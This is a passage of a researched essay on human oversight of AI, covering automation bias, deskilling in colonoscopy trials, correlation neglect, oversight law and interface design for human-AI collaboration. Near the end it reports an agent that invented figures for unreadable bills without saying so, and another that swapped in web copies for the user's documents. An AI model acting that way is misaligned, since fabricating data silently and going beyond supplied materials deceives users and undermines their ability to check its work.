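| Correct overall | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Correct where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Correct where Sonnet was right | about 76% | about 84% |

The overall score hardly changed, but the raters became less useful as a check on Sonnet. Of the questions Sonnet got wrong, they answered more than a third correctly on their own, but only a fifth with its suggestions. In a second kind of help, Gemini split each question into smaller ones and left the uncertain parts to the person. This raised the overall score to 64.5%, but the raters' accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell similarly, from 36.2% to 21.8%. Gemini often left little for the person to do,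 and on one set of questions it filled in 96% of the parts itself.

Shi and colleagues did not run a controlled comparison of raters with and without help, so something other than the suggestions may account for part of the fall. But Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern. When people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about, their accuracy rose by 17 points where the model was right and by 5 points where it was wrong. The 5-point rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

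Shi and colleagues also tried to build a rule for choosing between the person's answer and the model's in each case. They tested 260 combinations of tasks, models and ways of measuring confidence. Even with the best available rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than always using whichever of the two was better overall.

The raters deferred to the machine too easily, whereas the clinicians in the four unsuccessful medical studies didn't defer enough. The people and tasks were very different, but the clinicians also committed to a diagnosis before they saw the machine's, while the raters saw the machine's suggestions first. Shi and colleagues propose asking for the person's judgment first, to preserve the corrections that people can make to the machine's output. That might work, but the medical studies suggest that it could also lead people to reject corrections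 they need.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also misuse advice when they combine it with their own opinion, even if they weigh it sensibly on its own. Suppose a doctor suspects a rare disease, and then the software flags it too. The agreement feels like confirmation, but it confirms less if the software used the same evidence as the doctor.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the software each detect 70% of cases, and each raises a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If only one examines a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it, working from separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%.

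Now suppose the doctor and the software are both looking at the same smudge on an X-ray, and the software always flags what the doctor flags. The second flag adds nothing, so the chance is still 6.5%. If the software repeats only half of the doctor's false alarms and the other figures stay the same, the chance after two flags is about 9%. A doctor who assumes that the two opinions are independent will put the chance at 83% in both cases, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

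It can make advice worse than useless. Suppose an estate agent estimates the price of a house by averaging four recent sales nearby, all equally informative. Software gives her the average of two sales. She treats this as two more sales and averages all six.

| The two sales behind the software's advice | Change in her average squared error |
|---|---|
| Both new to her | −33% |
| One new, one already among her four | −11% |
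| Both already among her four | +11% |

In the last row, the software's advice contains nothing new, but two of the agent's four sales now count double, so her estimate depends too much on them. An agent who knew which sales the software had used could avoid this by ignoring the ones she already had, and advice could then never make her worse off. The house is an invented example, simplified from the model that Amin and colleagues use.

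In the model, the effect of improving the machine depends on how much its evidence overlaps with the person's. When the machine's evidence is mostly new, even people who neglect correlation gain from a weak machine, and the team beats either partner until the machine becomes good enough to do better alone. With moderate overlap, a weak machine makes people perform worse, a somewhat better one makes a good partner, and a very good one should work alone. With high overlap, the team is never best. If machines keep improving and people never learn to use them better, the machine alone eventually does best in every case.

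That last result depends on people continuing to make the same mistake and on the machine drawing on a fixed pool of evidence. A new sensor, or a doctor who spends more time talking to patients, could change the overlap. The model gives hospitals a practical reason to have doctors concentrate on information the software lacks.

Language models learn from what people write, so their judgments may overlap with people's more than is helpful. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that the errors of people and language models in forecasting and social science tend to go in the same direction. This matters most when the person doesn't know how good the model is. If the errors went in opposite directions, a cautious person could be sure of gaining from the advice of even a slightly informative model, but when they go in the same direction, that guarantee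 requires a better model or a less accurate person. Asking the models to focus on what other forecasters might have missed reduced the problem but did not reliably remove it.

In an experiment reported in 2023, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues studied correlation neglect among professional radiologists. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not consistently do so. Amin and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that the predictions sometimes made diagnoses worse.

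Agarwal's team traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, much as the clinicians did in the four unsuccessful medical studies. This does the most harm when the radiologist and the AI disagree. The radiologists also treated the prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came partly from the same image, which makes a radiologist too sure when the AI agrees.

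The team concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually send each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and seldom to a radiologist with the AI's prediction. This would keep the benefit of the clinical history without the double counting. But the person or program assigning the cases needs a reliable sign of when the AI is likely to be wrong, and the model's confidence provided none on the deception tasks that Xu and colleagues used.

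## Whether people in the loop stay attentive and skilled

Most experiments on people working with AI last an hour or two, and participants assess the AI's advice with the skills they already have. Over ten years, though, working with an AI system can change how closely a radiologist examines images and which skills she retains.

### Bainbridge's operators

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed process plants and flight decks where computers handled normal operation and people stood by for trouble. Designers who thought operators unreliable still left them every task that nobody knew how to automate. Licklider had refused to count much the same workers as partners of their machines.

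The operators had to watch the system and take over if it failed, but the skills needed to take over fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching a computer do this, a former expert may overshoot too, and then can't tell whether the plant has a fault or he misjudged the adjustment. He also takes over without knowing what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing.

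More reliable machines make it harder for people to stay skilled. Suppose a doctor used to read 1,000 scans a year. If software handles 90% of them, she reads 100, and if it handles 99%, she reads 10, which are probably the hardest. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators. A hospital that bought the software to save money is unlikely to have budgeted for this training.

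Bainbridge thought people were no better suited to watching. She cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on something for only about half an hour if very little is happening. An alarm can do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when it is broken. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are".

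Bainbridge's most serious irony was that a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She called checking such decisions "an impossible task".

The half-hour limit doesn't directly apply to a doctor who must record a decision on every scan, because she has more to do than someone watching a dial. But the argument about lost practice fully applies to her.

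### Going along with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgment or the evidence contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the machine did not prompt them to. Sánchez's (2026) review of the medical evidence, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment on each type of error.

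In the first experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In the second experiment, ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

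Sánchez rightly warns against treating these figures as rates for ordinary practice, because the experimenters planted far more errors than a real system makes. But people don't necessarily do better in ordinary practice. If Bainbridge was right about attention, readers may be less likely to notice an error when it occurs in one case in a thousand than when errors occur in one case in three or four.

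Training people to evaluate AI output critically may not be enough to stop them from accepting its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included such training. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the errors lowered the average score on the other three by about 23 percentage points.

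Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. It also can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none, because no group worked without AI. But the doctors were trained and free to ignore the AI, and they still accepted a good deal of its bad advice.

Part of the problem is how people take advice in general. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, doctors given the same wrong advice did about equally badly whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more as its advice gets harder to check. A doctor can look at a flagged spot on an image in a second, but checking a proposed diagnosis can take nearly as much thought as making one.

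### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Loss of skill, or deskilling, shows up when people work without the machine. The best measurements of it come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a flexible camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Hospitals track the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

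In late 2021, four Polish clinics installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. As part of a trial, it turned on automatically for some dates and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

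| | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before installation | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After installation, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After installation, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the rate fell by 6 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. Anyone who compared only the days with AI and the days without it would have concluded that the software raised the rate by nearly 3 points, even though the doctors were finding fewer adenomas than before on both kinds of day. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way.

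The same row also gives some reason to doubt their explanation. If the doctors had only come to rely on the software, they should have done at least as well with it on as they did before it was introduced. They did worse, which could be chance, but the clinics had also become busier. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, the clinics used the freed capacity to see patients on their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

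"Deskilling" is also a strong word for a change over three months in doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience. To rule out other changes over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to shift much in so short a period. By the same reasoning, the doctors are just as unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. A lapse of attention on days when the usual prompts didn't appear is more plausible, and fits the researchers' suggestion that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, but these are rare, so a modest fall would have been hard to detect.

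Some doctors thought the fall might reflect a sensible change of habits. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study. A doctor who trusts the software to spot growths may spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software is missing or misleading. Nobody measured whether the Polish doctors had redirected their effort. In a published reply, three of the study's authors called it "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

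One of those three, Yuichi Mori, also worked on a larger Norwegian trial. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

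| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors did not benefit from the software and lost nothing measurable after it was removed. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had it. But their detection rate after it was removed, adjusted for differences between the patients, was almost the same as at the start, so they seem to have learned nothing lasting from it.

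The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any dependence had time to wear off. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. Even if skill does recover, a hospital that has bought such software will rarely remove it for good, so its doctors will be more like the Polish ones, working without it for a day when a system fails. The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, and three of the less experienced ones did no more than 25 examinations each after the software was removed.

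Longer reliance on automation may weaken skills more. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on an automated, non-AI system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Skills that people never learn

Bainbridge also worried about the operators' successors. The first people to supervise automated plants had learnt by running plants by hand, but later generations would not have that experience.

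Software development is the nearest modern case that has been tested in an experiment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior developers two tasks using a Python library that none of them knew, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On average, the assistant did not save a significant amount of time. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code. Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and whose researchers ran the trial, points out that people will need that skill to oversee AI.

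According to InfoQ (2026), participants who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Participants chose their own approach, so the first group may have scored higher because they were keener to learn. Even they did only about as well as the average developer without AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles without AI before and after a period of optional AI help. It also links weaker learning to help that replaced people's own reasoning.

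Tests taken without AI may show who has learnt. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, those whose practice showed more of a pattern associated with AI use improved more slowly, but this did not hold for users linked to the teams for two elite contests. The study's explanation is that qualifying for such contests selects people who used AI to get more out of practice and excludes those who used it to avoid practising.

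Some tools do seem to build skill. In the call-centre study by Brynjolfsson and other economists, workers who had been using software that suggested replies still dealt with customers faster during outages than they had before they got it. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to grade 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, and found that the quality of play rose after AlphaGo's victories in 2016. The professionals could study with programs but had to play their matches without them. In both cases, people may have learnt because they saw many examples of good work and still had to produce the next reply or move themselves.

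Some lost skills are not worth saving. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, the technology can deal with many of those complications without the surgeon having to open the abdomen. His argument is fair when a machine has taken over a job completely, but it doesn't help a hospital that keeps a doctor specifically to catch the software's mistakes, because she needs the old skill every day the software is working.

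### What the law requires of an overseer

Lawmakers increasingly rely on people in the loop. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess welfare claims, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, override it, and stop the system. For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other features, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

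The Act does not generally require a person to approve each output, so an overseer may supervise a system that decides by itself. Unusually for a statute, it names automation bias, but its remedy is to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency. The doctors in Pakistan still followed bad advice after 20 hours of training in how to evaluate AI output. Article 14 does not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch.

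These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws has until 2 August 2028.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, sets a stricter rule for one kind of medical decision. Health insurers may use AI to review requests for treatment, but only a licensed doctor or another qualified professional may refuse, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. The decision must take account of the patient's own medical history.

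A case from before the law shows how hard that is to enforce. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months using a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna answered that the system sped up payments and that the reviews took place after patients had received care. A licensed doctor had signed every refusal, so a regulator would have had to look beyond the signatures to find out whether anybody had read the files.

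### Somebody to blame

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks that many such rules do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, for the reasons illustrated by the experiments on automation bias.

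His second, more damaging argument is that when critics object that an algorithm is unfair or inaccurate, the government can answer that a person makes the final decision. This takes much of the force out of the objection, and the agency adopts a system that it might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. If the system then does harm, the front-line official who approved its output takes the blame instead of the agency or the company that sold the software.

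Wisconsin's Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 2016 when it allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, even though the company kept its method secret. The court allowed this partly because judges remained free to disregard the score. That freedom protects defendants only if judges can tell when the score is wrong. In the later bail experiment by Ben-Michael and colleagues, seeing a score did not make a judge's decisions more accurate.

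In 2018 an Uber test car with its software in control killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a video on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed her inattention, but it also faulted Uber for doing too little about the complacency that comes from monitoring an automated system. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system as the front of a car absorbs a collision. The driver behaved badly, but Uber had given her a job that people do poorly, according to research that was already three decades old when Bainbridge cited it.

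Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before they go ahead. This puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system. But nobody demands the same evidence from the unaided caseworkers the algorithm would assist or replace, so a strict version of this rule could protect a worse process.

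A defender of human oversight can accept most of this and still want a person in the loop for reasons other than accuracy. A defendant can ask a judge for reasons and appeal against them, and a patient can complain about a doctor to a body that can revoke the doctor's licence. Sánchez notes that responsibility for an algorithm's decision is spread among its developers, the organisation that deployed it and its users, whereas a clinician's decision belongs to an identifiable person. A patient may also agree to an operation only if a surgeon has decided that it is right, and that preference deserves respect even if it leads to somewhat less accurate decisions, provided that the patient knows this. Bainbridge had already observed that the public will not accept some high-risk systems without a human component.

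But it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they can control. Sánchez describes how a doctor may be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a right one. The body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England has reportedly received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, so courts may soon have to address this problem.

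Accountability doesn't require a reviewer for every decision. The hospital director who bought the software can answer for its error rate and, unlike the doctor on duty, can replace the software. Similarly, consent can justify a right to a human decision on request without requiring a person to review every case. These arguments support giving named people real power over a system, but give little support to having someone sign off on each output.

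### What a reviewer would need

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham particularly feared that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Control here means being able to direct and stop AI development, which is a different job from reviewing insurance claims. The monitoring task that Bainbridge called impossible is even harder in this case, since the overseers would be judging research they might not be able to follow. The compact's independent checks and incident reports may therefore matter more than its promise of oversight, because they depend less on one person's vigilance.

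A government that requires a human reviewer for ordinary decisions could specify what the reviewer needs to review them properly. Time is the easiest requirement to specify. A reviewer with 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, and one with 2,000 has about 14 seconds. The reviewer also needs the authority to reject an output without being penalized, and preferably some information that the machine lacks.

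To keep doctors in practice, Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and to measure doctors' performance with and without it separately. Bainbridge proposed much the same for her operators, a short period of manual control in each shift, and added that if this seemed laughable, the company must provide a simulator. If working without AI means that some patients get a worse examination, that is a reason to use recorded cases where possible.

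Finally, somebody has to check whether reviewers catch mistakes. Real errors may be too rare to measure this, so the organisation can plant known ones, as airport security does by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 67% and 89%, which is precise enough to distinguish careful review from approving cases without checking them. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it, so reviewers should know that the tests exist and see the results. An agency whose reviewers miss too many planted errors could give them fewer cases or better training. If they still miss too many, the agency should stop telling the public that a person makes the decision.

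## What designers build differently under each framing

A reviewer with enough time and authority can still fail because of how engineers built the software. Suppose a manufacturer receives a 40-page contract from a supplier and wants to know which clauses to change before signing. It could buy software that reviews the contract on its own, or software that helps one of its lawyers review it. The two products might use the same language model, but their designers would make different choices.

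| Design choice | Software that reviews alone | Software that helps a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Contracts, paired with the versions that companies signed | The same contracts, plus the drafts, searches and notes that lawyers made along the way |
| What the user sees | A finished mark-up and a summary | Each doubtful clause beside the company's usual wording, with sources |
| Speed | An hour is fine, since nobody is waiting | A few seconds, or the lawyer loses her place |
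| Who starts | The software, when the contract arrives | The lawyer, or the software if an interruption seems worthwhile |
| When the meaning is unclear | Pick the likeliest reading and carry on | Show both readings and ask |

The company could also buy the first product and have a lawyer approve the results. The lawyer would be a human in the loop, but she would see only the mark-up and the summary. To check whether the software had missed a dangerous clause, she would have to read all 40 pages, which is the work the company bought the software to avoid.

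### Levels of automation

Engineers have had a scale for these design choices since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels of automation in a report on remotely controlled undersea machines. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 the computer acts and then reports what it did, and at level 8 it reports only if asked. At level 10 it ignores the person.

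The grocery program with an "approve" button is at level 5, whether the cook reads the list or taps without looking. The scale describes what the computer may do, so it doesn't measure whether the person is thinking.

It also treats a job as a single thing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the job into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. The contract software might automatically find every liability clause and compare it with the company's usual wording, then offer the lawyer two replacements and leave her to choose one and send it. Software that works alone would find and compare clauses in much the same way, so the two products differ mainly in the last two functions.

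Automating the first two functions can do harm even when a person makes the decision. If software finds 95% of the risky clauses and a lawyer reads only those, she will miss at least the other 5%, however good her judgment is.

Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the ten levels more seriously than anyone expected. A 2012 report for the US Defense Science Board called them unproductive as a scientific basis for planning. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with another critic that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can fail to match real life. The levels are still useful for describing a product, but a designer can't use them to predict how well its users will perform.

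### When to act and when to ask

Designers usually fix a level of automation when they build a product, but software can also vary how much it does from one moment to the next. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the software can take the next step. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gives a rule for when the software should take it. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research wrote the paper in response to a dispute between researchers who wanted agents that act for the user and others who wanted better controls for the user to operate directly.

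His example was LookOut, a program that worked inside Microsoft's email software. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to schedule a meeting because of it. It had learnt from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to her calendar. Depending on the probability, it did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment for her to correct.

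The rule is to choose whichever option has the highest expected value. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, then:

value of acting = p × (value if she wants it) + (1 − p) × (value if she doesn't)

The values of asking and of doing nothing have the same form. Suppose the contract software is considering whether to replace a liability clause, and its designers choose these values on a scale from 0 to 1 (the numbers are invented):

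| | Lawyer wants the change | Lawyer doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the clause | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask her | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Asking scores 0.1 lower than the best outcome in either column because it interrupts her. With these values, the software should do nothing if *p* is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 90%, and replace the clause without asking if it is above 90%.

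The thresholds depend on how much an interruption or an unwanted change lowers the score. If the lawyer is busy and an interruption lowers the score by 0.3, the software should ask only when *p* is between 60% and 70%. If an interruption still lowers it by only 0.1, but an unwanted change scores 0.8 instead of 0 because she can undo it with one click, the software should make the change whenever *p* is above 50%. This is a good reason to make actions reversible, since they then need less checking in advance.

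Horvitz also wanted software to do less when it was uncertain. If LookOut couldn't identify the day a message referred to, it showed the whole week and let the user pick. It also waited longer before offering help with longer messages, because Horvitz found that people wanted more time with them first.

The values entered into the formula can favour augmentation or autonomy, though the formula itself favours neither. A company that wants to save lawyers' time will assign a high penalty to interruptions, so its software will seldom ask questions. The formula also counts only a question's effect on the present contract, so it leaves out any benefit to the lawyer's skills from answering unless somebody adds it. LookOut let users set the values or the thresholds themselves, which at least gave the decision to the person being interrupted.

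Modern agents can hold longer conversations than LookOut could. Snorkel AI's *Collaborative Gym* presents a test environment in which a person and an agent work on the same task and either can speak or act at any time. The tasks were planning trips, writing the related-work section of a research paper and analysing tables. When real users judged the results, the best collaborative agents consistently beat agents that worked alone. However, the researcher presenting the work said that models were still weak at communicating and at keeping track of the situation.

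### Passing a case to a person

Horvitz's *p* is the probability that the user has a particular goal. The software's own answer may also be uncertain, and a designer can have the software pass such cases to a person.

The obvious method is to pass on every case in which the software's confidence is low. This ignores how well the person would do. In a method called learning to defer, engineers train the software on both partners' records, so that it passes on a case only when:

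chance that the person is right − cost of asking > chance that the software is right

Suppose a contract has equal numbers of three kinds of clause, asking has no downside, and the software's estimate of its own reliability is exact. The accuracy figures here are also invented.

| Kind of clause | Software right | Lawyer right | Passed on if confidence is below 80% | Passed on by learning to defer |
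|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment dates | 99% | 96% | No | No |
| Obscure foreign rules | 70% | 60% | Yes | No |
| Liability for this company's products | 85% | 95% | No | Yes |
| **Accuracy on the whole contract** | **84.7%** | **83.7%** | **81.3%** | **88.0%** |

The confidence rule does worse than the software alone because it sends the lawyer clauses on which she is even less accurate than the software. Learning to defer sends her the clauses where her knowledge gives her an advantage over it. This method divides the work between them, an arrangement that did relatively well in Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's surveys of experiments.

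The method requires records of what lawyers decided on their own about the same clauses, along with the right answers, and most companies have neither. It also assumes that the lawyer will keep performing as she did in those records. If she now sees only a third of the clauses, her accuracy may fall, and engineers will have to measure it again.

An interface can collect some of these records by making the user commit to a view first. The lawyer marks the clauses that worry her before the software shows its own list. This keeps her judgment independent, which is why Shi, Christ and colleagues proposed it. It also records two answers for every clause, hers and the software's. Learning to defer requires such pairs, although somebody must still establish which answers were right.

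A lawyer who has to give her own view first must read the whole contract, so the software saves her little time. She may also defend her first answer, as the clinicians did in four of the seven medical studies. A designer might therefore ask for her view first only on clauses where a mistake would be expensive, and then show her the wording that caused any disagreement before showing the software's assessment.

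### High automation and high control

On the ten-level scale, every increase in automation takes some control away from the person. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that this trade-off is often unnecessary. He puts automation and human control on separate axes and wants most designers to aim for a high level of both.

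Shneiderman's clearest example is a device that relieves patients' pain after surgery. With little automation and little control, a drip delivers a fixed dose of morphine. More automation alone would let a machine vary the dose using the time of day and sensor data, but sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. More control alone would let the patient squeeze a trigger for another dose, with a lock that blocks further doses for six to ten minutes and a limit on the total over a few hours. In the design he prefers, the patient still squeezes the trigger, software chooses a safe dose for that patient and explains any limit, and staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of devices.

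A phone's camera also combines the two. It sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands, while the user frames the picture and sees it before taking it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the friend behind it, the user can touch the friend's face on the screen to refocus.

Shneiderman doesn't think every system should combine high automation with high human control. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and someone learning the piano wants to do the playing. He gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of too much automation. Its flight-control software relied on a single sensor, and Boeing neither mentioned the software in the manual nor trained pilots to override it. But he thinks good design can combine automation with control so often that the old argument between AI and IA now has little point.

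That dismissal is too quick, because his examples share features that much office work lacks. A photographer can judge a picture at a glance and take another, and a patient knows better than any machine whether she is in pain. A lawyer, by contrast, may not learn that a clause was bad until a dispute three years later. The number of decisions also matters. If the software makes 300 small judgments about a contract and the lawyer has half an hour, she has six seconds for each. She can still set rules in advance, such as never accepting unlimited liability, and check a few clauses closely. This gives her real control over the policy but little over the individual judgments. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) similarly warns that trading programs could destabilise a market before any trader could react, which would make the trader's authority meaningless.

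Human control can also weaken over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design of current agents makes oversight difficult and that long use erodes the mental abilities oversight requires. Companies tell users to "double-check" the output but give them almost no means of doing so. If the paper is right, a product could start out high on both of Shneiderman's axes and lose human control without anyone changing the software. Shneiderman concedes that his framework leaves open the difficult questions of lost skill and vigilance. He also calls for objective measures of control, because without them a company can claim that almost any product gives its users plenty of control.

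### One step or the whole job

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared the two ways of using AI by recording the keystrokes, mouse movements and screens of 48 freelancers. Three freelancers did each of 16 tasks, such as analysing data, writing reports and designing a logo. They could use any tools they liked, and about a quarter of the recordings showed them using AI.

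Most workers who used AI gave it a single step, such as suggesting ideas for a logo. They worked 24.3% faster than people without AI, and their sequence of steps matched that of unaided workers 77% of the time. The others handed AI the whole task and were 17.7% slower than people without it. They spent their time reviewing and debugging what it produced, and their sequence of steps matched that of unaided workers only 40% of the time.

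These figures are weak evidence about the two designs. By the study's percentages, about 12 of the 48 recordings involved AI, and only about three of those involved handing over the whole task. The freelancers also chose how to use AI, and Wang and colleagues report that those who handed over everything tended to have less expertise, so they might have been slower anyway. Above all, the result is about the agents of 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and an agent that makes fewer mistakes leaves less to debug.

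The researchers also gave the tasks to four agent systems working alone. The agents took 88% less time than people on the tasks that both completed. The two whose costs the researchers could estimate cost $0.94 and $2.39 a task, compared with $24.79 for a person. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. One agent failed a task because it couldn't navigate to the right files. When the work was divided so that a person fetched the files, the agent completed the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

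The mistakes were often hard to see. One agent couldn't read some scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. A person who received only the spreadsheet would have had to go back to the bills to discover the problem. Another agent had trouble reading company reports the user had supplied, and searched the web for other copies instead.

### Agents that can keep up

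Unger and Narayanan want researchers to treat such difficulties as technical problems in their own right. In their October 2026 agenda, they argue that computer science spends too much of its effort on automation and has no systematic programme for building AI that collaborates with people, though they don't oppose all automation. They would steer AI from the bottom up, through the market.

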